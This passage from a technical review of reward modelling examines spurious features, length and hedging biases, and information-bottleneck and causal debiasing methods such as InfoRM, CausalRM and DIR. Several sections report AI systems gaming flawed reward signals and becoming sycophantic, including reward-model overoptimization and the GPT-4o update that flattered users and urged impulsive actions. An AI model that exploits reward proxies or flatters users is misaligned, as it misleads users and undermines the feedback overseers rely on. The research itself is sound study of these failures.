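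$$r_{\parallel}(\tau) = \frac{(\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi)\,(\psi\cdot\theta)}{\|\psi\|^2}$$

to the score. Training makes this contribution predict the winner. In the stricter version of the method, it also penalises any difference between the two attempts in the rest of the score.

The stated reason "the cube is larger" gives the same ψ in both tasks. If ψ·θ has the same sign in both, φ(τ)·ψ must be higher for the winner in both. Size meets this condition, but neither colour does. With a single task, these equations would allow the network to place colour in the direction of ψ. The reasons help by indicating that the same feature decided the comparisons in both tasks.

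With 1,000 comparisons per task, accuracy on the picking task with swapped colours was 60% without reasons and 82% with the stricter version of ReCouPLe. A method that used the same reasons only as an extra prediction target reached 62%. ReCouPLe reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons. In two harder tasks with camera images, the background colour always revealed the winner during training. After the researchers reversed the colours, a model without reasons was right in only 37% of comparisons in one task and 23% in the other, so it was mostly following the background. The less strict version of ReCouPLe reached 79% and 90%.

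The simulator always gave a reason that had affected the preference. The paper acknowledges that people's reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect. They could also be systematically misleading. A rater impressed by an answer's length might sincerely say that the answer was thorough, and that reason would support the wrong feature.

### What stronger compression could repair

When the data contain the necessary evidence but not enough of it, stronger compression usually makes training less likely to select the causal rule if that rule is the longer one. If training multiplies the penalty on the model's description length by λ, the number of labels needed to select the longer rule is also multiplied by λ. In the earlier length and correctness example, doubling the penalty would raise the threshold from about 1,900 labels to about 3,800. In the UltraFeedback experiment, a penalty might make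 the estimated weights less noisy, but it would pull them towards the values that are simplest to describe, and there is no reason to expect those to be one quarter and three quarters.

Making the causal rule shorter is more promising. On the scratching task, Tien and colleagues added data, enlarged the networks, used perfect labels and removed irrelevant inputs, but the robot still failed. Performance improved dramatically when they added one input that recorded whether a proper scratch had occurred. The reward model could already have computed this from positions and forces, but only with a complicated rule.

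Stronger compression can help when the spurious rule is the longer one. A rule that stores a different colour for each of two tasks is probably longer than one that uses size for both. In one case, Tien and colleagues found that a smaller network matched the true reward less closely than a larger one on the training data, but more closely in the situations the robot reached when optimising the learned reward. This was not a general pattern, since larger networks did better at feeding when they had the most data. Tien and colleagues had also tuned weight decay, a form of compression pressure, but it did not prevent the failures.

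If the information is missing altogether, compression can only choose among rules that fit the data equally well. When every objective matches its prompt type, "prefer the harmless answer to a harmful request" fits the votes as well as "prefer the harmless answer if the rater cares about harmlessness". A compressor will choose the shorter rule, which may happen to be right. A confounder is worse, because using the spurious feature improves predictions. In the earlier invented example where length stood in for clarity, a penalty strong enough to remove length would have removed correctness first.

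Even if we knew exactly what raters approve of, approval could still differ from quality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to know what the person values. The observer has to explain the behaviour as a set of values and a way of acting on them. If we reverse the values and also make the person act against them, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation is hardly any longer. They argue that, in any reasonable programming language, the simplest explanations include one in which people want exactly what they choose. Under that explanation, a rater who picks long answers wants long answers, even if the rater wanted correct ones and mistook length for a sign of correctness.

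## Biases observed in trained reward models and the systems tuned on them

To tell whether a reward model's bias is spurious or comes from its raters, we have to measure what raises the model's score separately from what raises people's approval. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the scores of five reward models in detail. Four were close to the best available on RewardBench2, a standard test of whether reward models rank good answers above bad ones. The fifth was an older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

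### What raises the score

Fein and colleagues measured length bias with school maths problems, because a solution can become longer and stay correct. A language model wrote a correct solution of about 171 words and an incorrect one of about 184, then expanded the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that ignored length would choose the short correct solution over the incorrect one as often as it chose the expanded one.

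They measured the effect of hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers. To measure sycophancy, they took questions the reward model answered correctly and had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the padded correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with the user's wrong answer |
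|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward long answers. It did not distinguish concise correct solutions from incorrect ones, but usually scored the correct solution higher once that solution was padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think the curation overcorrected.

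On maths questions, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version only 0.7% of the time, even though a wrong answer ought to score higher when it is hedged.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question also affected accuracy. As the correct option moved between positions A and D, DeBERTa's accuracy on maths questions varied with a standard deviation of 27.7 points. The effect was sometimes tiny. For Skywork-Llama on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the standard deviation was 0.8 points.

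Sycophancy is harder to interpret because agreeing with the user is often right. When the user suggested the correct answer, the AllenAI model agreed 99.6% of the time. If users who suggest an answer are usually right, a reward model can learn to favour agreement from raters who care only about correctness. It could also learn this from raters who prefer responses that agree with the user, and these tests cannot distinguish the two explanations.

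Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to text in the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they compared the probability that each of ten language models assigned to the text with the median of the other nine. If a reward model favoured one model's style, its scores would correlate with this measure. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and the measure for Qwen2.5-7B.

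They suggest that reward models may favour styles that were common in their training data. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B, including DeBERTa, which is older than Qwen2.5 and so cannot have been trained on its answers. Text to which Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability may be better, or may share some other feature that reward models score highly. Of the five measurements, this is the weakest evidence of a bias and the only one that relies on correlation alone.

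### Removing a direction from the score

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the biases without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers *h* before its last layer converts the list into a score. They averaged *h* over padded solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents length. With *p* as that direction, scaled to length one, the correction is

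$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting α to 1 removes the component of *h* along *p*. If the last layer is linear with weights *w*, the score changes by −α(*p*·*h*)(*w*·*p*). Suppose *p*·*h* is 3 higher for a padded answer and *w*·*p* is −0.5. Padding then lowered the original score by 1.5 points, and the correction removes that penalty.

The length correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5% and left its accuracy on concise ones almost unchanged. It cut DeBERTa's accuracy on padded solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, which removed the bias but revealed that the model had relied on little else. For hedging, the average loss of accuracy fell from 22.6 points to about zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction.

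The correction also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction. In another test, each answer came with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama.

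The correction for sycophancy mostly made Skywork-Qwen-8B less willing to agree with users, even when they were right. On one set of questions, the model gave in to wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time after the correction, down from 36.5%. But when the user was right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, the rate at which it accepted the suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into two classes. Length, hedging and answer order are "low-complexity" because removing a few directions largely corrects them, at least in some models. Sycophancy and sensitivity to style are "high-complexity". They also trained a linear classifier on *h*, removed the direction it used and trained a second one. For length in the AllenAI model, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, close to chance, so a single direction held nearly all the linear information.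 A classifier trained to separate agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones reached an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.77, even before any removal. The reward models do not appear to represent harmful agreement separately from helpful agreement, so there is no direction to remove.

When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, the length correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four stronger models changed by at most 0.2 points.

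### Correlation and causal effects

Across RewardBench2, the AllenAI model's scores correlated with length at +0.37, but padding a correct maths solution made it less likely to win. These results do not strictly conflict, because they come from different kinds of text. But someone who saw only the correlation would have concluded that the model rewards length, and might have adjusted the model in the wrong direction.

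Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain how such errors arise. The obvious way to measure a bias is to compare the average score of answers that have a feature with the average score of answers that lack it. This comparison also includes the effect of everything that tends to accompany the feature. It overstates the bias when the accompanying features raise the score, and understates it, or even reverses its sign, when they lower it. What we want is the average change in score *R* when only the feature changes:

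$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big],$$

where *X* is the prompt and *Y*(1) and *Y*(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the feature.

A language model can rewrite a text to change one attribute, but it tends to change other things too. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 and its rewrite scored −5.6, apparently because GPT-4o had also fixed the typos. Comparing these two scores would make it look as if starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

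Reber and colleagues solve this with the double rewrite, which Bharadwaj and colleagues later used. It compares the first rewrite with a second one that restores the original feature. Here the second rewrite began with a vowel again, had no typos and scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of misspelled words, the simple comparison and the single rewrite gave increasingly wrong estimates, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

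The method is provably unbiased if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. Length may violate the first condition, because a language model may add information when it lengthens an answer and remove some when it shortens one. These changes would not cancel.

Reber and colleagues applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models of 2024. It gave much smaller effects than the simple comparison for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger effects for positive sentiment. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly a measurement artifact. They also examined a reward model designed to fix several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. Its improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

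Later audits use rewriting to search for previously unsuspected biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which Wang and colleagues rewrote answers without changing their length, then had them judged by the reward model Skywork-Llama and by a strong language model. For 10 of the 17 features tested, the reward model preferred the rewritten answer and the language model preferred the original. These features included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

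### Which biases raters share

Observational evidence suggests that people favour longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), an answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more rating points, after accounting for the prompt, the language model and the order of the answers. This was the strongest association of any feature in the study, although the survey of participants' priorities had not asked about length. However, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found no discernible difference in average length between the answers its raters preferred and those they rejected.

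Neither result isolates the effect of padding, because longer answers often contain more content. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is an extreme case. It compared answers generated to differ in quality, and the better answer was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. People chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, but they could have been responding to either quality or length. *JudgmentBench* then generated new versions with the lengths reversed and collected 300 more judgements from 12 annotators. It concluded that even this could not separate length from quality, since writing to a word count may change the content.

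The evidence on tone is closer to an experiment. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used a language model to make people's comments on others' personal conflicts sound more receptive while keeping the verdict and the reasons. The 196 participants favoured the receptive versions by about one point, both on whom they would listen to and on whose advice they preferred. Adjusting for length barely changed the estimates. The preference was no weaker when the verdict was that the person asking was at fault. A receptive tone is therefore probably a causal feature of approval, and a reward model that favours it has learned something true about its raters. The tone may even be part of a comment's quality, since people are more likely to use advice they are willing to hear.

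Flattery and agreement are more troubling. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. If agreement itself makes people prefer a response, a reward model that perfectly learned the causes of approval would reward agreement. Compression pressure would not favor ignoring agreement, since a rule that leaves out a real cause predicts people's preferences less well.

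The evidence about how raters respond to hedging is weaker. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* associates refusals and disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower, but answers with disclaimers may also be less useful. Raters seem less likely to be influenced by triple spaces or by whether the correct option is listed first, so those biases are probably spurious.

In the most direct comparison, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave people and reward models the same rewritten pairs, which varied in length, jargon, flattery and other features. The reward models scored the version with the exaggerated feature higher in more than 60% of pairs, and their preferences differed from the human majority's in about 40%. Some disagreement is inevitable with only three judges per pair, but this much suggests that reward models often rely on these features more than the people whose approval they are supposed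 to predict.

### How tuning amplifies a small error

Suppose a reward model wrongly adds 0.2 points for every hundred words. If two otherwise equal answers differ by a hundred words, it gives the longer one a 55% chance of winning instead of 50%. An error of this size would barely reduce its accuracy on held-out pairs.

Tuning can turn it into a large change in behaviour. With the usual penalty on drift from the starting model, whose strength is β, the best possible tuned model is

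$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model's answer lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, and the score adds *b* points per word, tuning with a KL penalty of weight β shifts the mean length by *bs*²/β and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. When *s* is 100 words, *b* is 0.002 and β is 0.05, the average answer becomes 400 words longer. That is four standard deviations above the old average, so raters would have seen almost no answers that long.

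Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the large model's score followed roughly

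$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back where it started at *d* = *a*/*b*. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the *d* inside the brackets.

In this experiment, the large reward model's scores were correct by definition, so the decline came entirely from what the smaller models had failed to learn. The decline could therefore be smaller if those models learned the causes of approval better.

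OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of amplification in a deployed system. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, this signal tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because model-written answers were reused as training data. It is unclear whether mentioning these creatures is a spurious feature, since it may really make an answer sound nerdier, but nobody intended to reward it this much.

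### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues studied what happens when developers correct a single bias and then tune on the corrected score. They trained a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama as the reward model and subtracted λ points from its score for every hundred tokens (word fragments). They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | Before tuning | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
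|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Without a length penalty, tuning changed very little. The run was short and capped answers at 256 tokens, so answers had little room to get longer. With the penalty, answers became shorter as intended, but the model became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both of these changes.

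Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to "reward bias substitution". Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already favour confident wording. The experiment shows that the penalty caused the harm, but it does not establish this mechanism, because the researchers never varied how much the reward model favoured confidence. The penalty was also large, since an extra hundred tokens at λ = 8 lowered the score by 8 points, and Skywork-Llama's average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench2 is about 20 points. A penalty that large might damage factual answers even if the reward model did not favour confident wording.

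They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can tell a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, a reward model gives one point each for length, confidence and quality, and the developer removes the point for length. If every feature has a variance of one in the starting model's answers, average quality after tuning changes by

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta}.$$

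The correction therefore improves quality if the starting model's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. This relationship between length and quality depends on the starting model's answers, so a benchmark made of other answers gives the same result either way. Developers have to tune a model on the corrected score, or at least use the score to select among the model's answers, and then measure several features of the result. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

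The same problem affects corrections based on correlation. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method that estimates the relationship between length and score across all prompts and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, it cut the average size of the overall correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and the correlation among those answers sometimes grew. For the AllenAI model on maths problems, it rose from 0.03 to 0.15, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

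A length penalty might increase sycophancy in one system and reduce it in another, so its effect is hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom others had judged to be in the wrong, and found that answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports the opposite association overall in Google's Gemini models, with longer answers rated as more sycophantic, but it does not establish whether the longer answers contained more flattery or the automated judges were reacting to length. In the tuning experiment, the penalty made no significant difference to how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

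### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

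The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response.

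If users' approval favoured agreeable answers, better causal learning would not have prevented this failure. The signal came directly from users, and a model that predicted their thumbs-up more accurately might have been even more sycophantic. But the effect of this signal is hard to isolate, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a test of each change on its own. Users may also have liked the new model for reasons unrelated to flattery.

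### Whether simplicity explains the biases

Several observations fit the idea that reward models favour features that are easy to describe. Length and hedging each lie mostly along a single direction in several of the models that Fein and colleagues tested. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) found that neurons in the early layers carry most of the signals behind the biases it studied. This suggests that reward models need little processing to detect those signals.

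Simplicity might explain why a reward model uses length at all, but it can't explain why four of the five score longer answers lower, because "the longer answer wins" and "the shorter answer wins" are equally short rules. The difference between DeBERTa and the newer models must therefore come from something else, most likely the data.

The division into low and high complexity does not measure description length either. The division depends on how a trained model represents a bias, and a feature can be quick to learn yet hard to separate from useful information. Sycophancy was among the weakest features in Redwood Research's comparison of what language models learn most easily, yet all five reward models show it. Raters may have rewarded sycophancy strongly enough for the models to learn it despite the difficulty, or the models may have learned a simpler rule, such as favouring answers that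 repeat what the user just suggested.

The three Skywork models allow a limited comparison because they share a training procedure but are built on different language models. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen version agreed with wrong suggestions 43% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter version 24%. We would expect this difference if a larger pretrained model allowed a shorter description of correctness, but also if larger models were simply better at the questions and more certain of their answers.

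To attribute a bias to simplicity, researchers would need to know how each feature affected the raters and how the features were correlated in the training pairs. They could then repeat the test that Marty and colleagues ran on digits to see whether the reward model switches from length to correctness at the predicted number of labels. An audit covers a model trained once on one dataset, so it cannot reveal this switch.

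## Reward models trained with a bottleneck or with causal information

A direct way to test the effect of compression is to train a reward model with added pressure to compress and compare it with one trained in the usual way. Researchers have mostly done this with an information bottleneck, which penalizes the information that the model's internal summary keeps about an answer. Others have trained reward models with information about which features should or should not matter, and their results help show how much compression achieves without that information.

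### The bottleneck objective

Let *X* be a prompt with its two answers, *Y* the rater's verdict, and *S* the summary from which the reward model computes its scores. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, train the model to maximise

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y).$$

The first term is the information that the summary contains about the verdict. The second is the information it contains about the answers beyond what the verdict reveals. The weight β sets how heavily that extra information is penalised, and is unrelated to the β that penalises drift during tuning.

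Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real text, so Miao and colleagues replace them with bounds. The network computes *S* from *X* without seeing *Y*, and therefore

$$I(X;S\mid Y) = I(X;S) - I(S;Y) \le I(X;S).$$

Penalising *I*(*X*;*S*) is slightly stricter and easier to handle. With this penalty, an extra bit about the answers is worth keeping only if it supplies at least β bits about the verdict.

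Any predictor of the verdict gives a lower bound on *I*(*S*;*Y*). If the predictor is the Bradley-Terry model, maximising this bound is the same as minimising the usual loss. For *I*(*X*;*S*), the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the summary's distribution for a given answer and any fixed reference distribution gives an upper bound. With a standard normal distribution as the reference, the loss for a chosen answer *c* and a rejected answer *r* becomes

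$$-\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big) + \beta\sum_{i\in\{c,r\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid i)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big),$$

where *g* turns a summary into a score.

In practice, the network gives each number in the summary a mean *m* and a spread *v*, then draws the number at random from that bell curve. Each number costs

$$\tfrac12\big(m^2+v^2-1-\ln v^2\big)$$

nats. A mean of 2 with a spread of 0.5 costs 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. A mean of 0 with a spread of 1 costs nothing, but then the number is pure noise and reveals nothing about the answer.

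### Information kept and complexity of the rule

The bottleneck's penalty does not depend on how the network computed the number, so a bottleneck and a complexity penalty can favour different features.

In the earlier example of length and correctness, raters chose the more correct answer in 90% of pairs and the longer answer in 80%, and the more correct answer was also the longer one in 87.5%. If each property favours the first and second answers equally often, recording which answer it favours takes one bit. Length then provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits of information about the raters' choice, and correctness provides 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

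| What the summary records | Bits about the verdict | Bits about the answers | Objective with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which answer is longer | 0.278 | 1 | 0.178 |
| Which answer is more correct | 0.531 | 1 | 0.431 |
| Both | 0.531 | 1.54 | 0.377 |

A one-bit summary should therefore record correctness. A complexity penalty favours length over correctness when labels are scarce, because the correctness rule takes 500 bits to state, whereas the bottleneck objective does not penalise the length of the rule.

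The number of labels still matters in practice, because a network has to learn to recognise correctness before its summary can include it. A bottleneck does not remove the network's tendency to learn length first. If the more correct answer is the longer one in every pair, both features carry 0.531 bits about the label and take one bit to record, so the bottleneck does not favour either.

A bottleneck can remove a confounded feature that a complexity penalty would keep. In the earlier example where length stood in for clarity, the shortest description kept length because adding it took only 30 bits. A bottleneck with β = 0.1 would leave length out. Recording which answer is longer takes about 0.68 bits even if the summary already contains correctness, so the penalty would be about 0.068, more than the 0.019 bits per label that length saves.

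The bottleneck would leave out length because length adds little to the prediction, whether or not it is a cause. In the same example, clarity did affect the raters, and it saved 0.069 bits per label. If clarity were unrelated to correctness and favoured either answer equally often, recording it would take one bit and add a penalty of 0.1. That penalty is larger than the saving, so the bottleneck would leave out clarity too.

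A score can also depend on a feature that the summary does not record separately. The Bradley-Terry model needs only one number per answer, the score. A network could add points for length before the bottleneck and pass on only the total. The penalty would then apply to that total as it would to any other number, and would not specifically discourage using length.

### InfoRM and its successor

Miao and colleagues built their main reward model from Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced the usual scoring layer with a layer that produces the summary, followed by a small network that turns the summary into a score. They tried summaries of 32, 64 and 128 numbers and values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. On harmlessness prompts, a summary of 128 numbers and a β of 0.1 worked best.

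Their first experiments followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a large reward model in place of human raters. With a standard reward model, that model's score kept rising late in tuning while the large model's score again fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers had randomly reversed a quarter of the training labels. Random reversals make labels less informative but do not favour any spurious feature, so this experiment does not test confounding.

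The researchers then trained reward models on human votes from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, tuned language models with them, and used GPT-4 to compare the answers. On helpfulness prompts, the model tuned with InfoRM won 54.5% of comparisons against the one tuned with a standard reward model and lost 12.0%. When the standard version also had a well-chosen penalty on drift, InfoRM won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. Against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, InfoRM won 41.1% and lost 25.5%.

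*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a longer follow-up, repeats the comparison with four language models. The table shows the reward models' accuracy, with the standard model first and InfoRM second. The last column uses new pairs from the same source as the training data. RewardBench is a general test of reward models, and RM-Bench tests whether they detect subtle errors and whether they are misled by style.

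| Language model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Familiar helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.9% → 68.7% | 62.1% → 63.3% | 73.6% → 73.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.9% → 71.2% | 61.1% → 61.5% | 73.4% → 73.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.0% → 72.1% | 61.8% → 62.2% | 73.7% → 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% → 78.5% | 65.6% → 66.2% | 74.7% → 74.4% |

We would expect this pattern if the bottleneck removed features that barely help on familiar data and mislead the model elsewhere. But the gains on RM-Bench, the more relevant test for spurious stylistic features, are only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

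Language models tuned with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers than those tuned with a standard reward model. InfoRM's training didn't identify length as a problem, so this is some of the best evidence that compression alone can weaken a particular bias. The evidence is indirect because a language model might also write shorter answers if tuning had changed it less overall. Scoring padded and unpadded versions of the same answer would be a better test.

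InfoRM did not stop reward hacking completely. On harmlessness prompts, answers got worse late in tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, a standard reward model with a drift penalty did better there than InfoRM without one, winning 37.8% of comparisons and losing 29.7%. Miao and colleagues therefore added a second penalty during tuning, based on how unusual an answer's summary *s* is:

$$D(s)=\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}.$$

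Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the summaries of answers written before tuning. If a summary is a single number, *D* is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. With this penalty, the Qwen model won 33.9% of comparisons against the same rival and lost 27.1%.

They chose this penalty because answers that GPT-4 had identified as reward hacking, based on excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition, tended to have unusual summaries. The measure can detect only changes that affect the summary. If the bottleneck had removed all information about length, padding would not change *D*, but it would not raise the score either. The penalty also discourages answers that are unusual because they are very good, so it limits the damage from a flawed score without making the score more causal.

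### Which features the bottleneck removes

Liu and Shukla's *Compression at a Cost* (2026) provides direct evidence about the summary's contents. They trained bottlenecked reward models on preference data about safety, then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break down another network's internal numbers into features that people can often recognise. They applied these just before and just after the bottleneck to track which features survived at different values of β.

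The spurious features that Liu and Shukla tracked disappeared after the bottleneck, but safety-relevant features also weakened. The standard reward model had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best bottlenecked one. They describe the bottlenecked models as "hyper-specialized safety auditors" that are worse at judging answers in general.

This appears to conflict with the follow-up to InfoRM, where the bottleneck improved RewardBench accuracy for all four language models. The training data may explain the difference. A bottleneck keeps information that predicts the training votes, and information about mathematics or writing does little to predict votes about safety. Miao and colleagues trained on votes about both helpfulness and harmlessness, which would have favoured more general information. The two sets of experiments may also have used different penalties, and nobody has tested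 these explanations directly.

The weakened safety features are a problem for the idea that a bottleneck separates causes from spurious features, because safety presumably affected the raters' verdicts in data collected to measure it. If the bottleneck weakened safety features as well as spurious ones, it was selecting on something other than causation, such as how much each feature contributed to prediction.

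The complete disappearance of spurious features also does not prove that they no longer affect the score. If the network had already added points for length to the total it passed on, an autoencoder might find no length feature afterwards even though length still affected the score. Similarly, a weaker safety feature in the summary does not necessarily mean that the score has become less sensitive to safety, although the lower RewardBench average suggests that the model lost something useful.

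### Splitting the representation in two

Yang and colleagues' method, CausalRM, divides the summary into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and computes the score from the causal part alone. A bottleneck limits what the causal part keeps. Another network has to reconstruct the language model's original representation from both parts together, so information removed from one part tends to move to the other.

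Another network, the adversary, is trained to predict the verdict from the non-causal part, as in the adversarial design that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested. Training reverses the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it back to the rest of the network, so the non-causal part changes in ways that make the prediction worse. If training succeeds, the non-causal part contains nothing that predicts the verdict.

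CausalRM does not need anyone to name the spurious features, but for the same reason it cannot separate them from causal ones. Adversarial training pushes whatever predicts the verdict out of the non-causal part of the representation, and spurious features predict the verdict by definition. In the example of length and correctness, training therefore pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the need to reconstruct the original representation pushes it into the causal part. Only the bottleneck works against keeping it there.

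The method therefore separates features that predict votes from features that do not. Yang and colleagues report that it makes reward models more accurate on mathematics and dialogue and less sensitive to length and sycophancy. If these results hold, the improvement probably comes from compression and the new architecture, because the training data contain no additional causal information.

### Penalties on named features

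A general bottleneck cannot guarantee the removal of any particular bias, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out, because its objective does not refer to the bias. Their method, DIR, penalises information about a named attribute *b*, such as which answer is longer. If $\hat Y$ is the reward model's predicted verdict, the aim is to maximise

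$$I(\hat Y;X) - \lambda\, I(\hat Y;b).$$

DIR also trains the reward model against a second network, which is trained to predict *b* from the reward model's internal representation. Unlike a penalty on simple correlation, this network can detect curved relationships, such as a preference for medium-length answers.

A reward model can ignore length and still make choices that carry information about it. In our example, a perfect judge of correctness would choose the longer answer in 87.5% of pairs, so its choices would carry 0.456 bits about length. DIR would penalise this judge for that information, even though padding an answer would never change its choice.

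If the penalty were strong enough to remove all that information, the model would have to choose the longer answer exactly half the time. At best, it would choose the shorter answer in the 12.5% of pairs where that answer is more correct and in another 37.5% where it is not, so it would find the more correct answer in only 62.5% of pairs. A moderate λ would also reduce accuracy, but by less.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a reward model *counterfactually invariant* to length if an answer would get the same score had its length been different. It is hard to write the same answer at another length, so they instead group answers by length and penalise differences between the groups' score distributions. They measure these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy, which finds the smooth function of the scores whose average differs most between two groups.

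Wang and colleagues note that equal distributions are necessary for invariance but do not guarantee it. Equal distributions are necessary only if the relevant content of answers is unrelated to length, as Wang and colleagues assume in their causal diagram. If longer answers are more often correct, an invariant reward model should give them higher scores on average.

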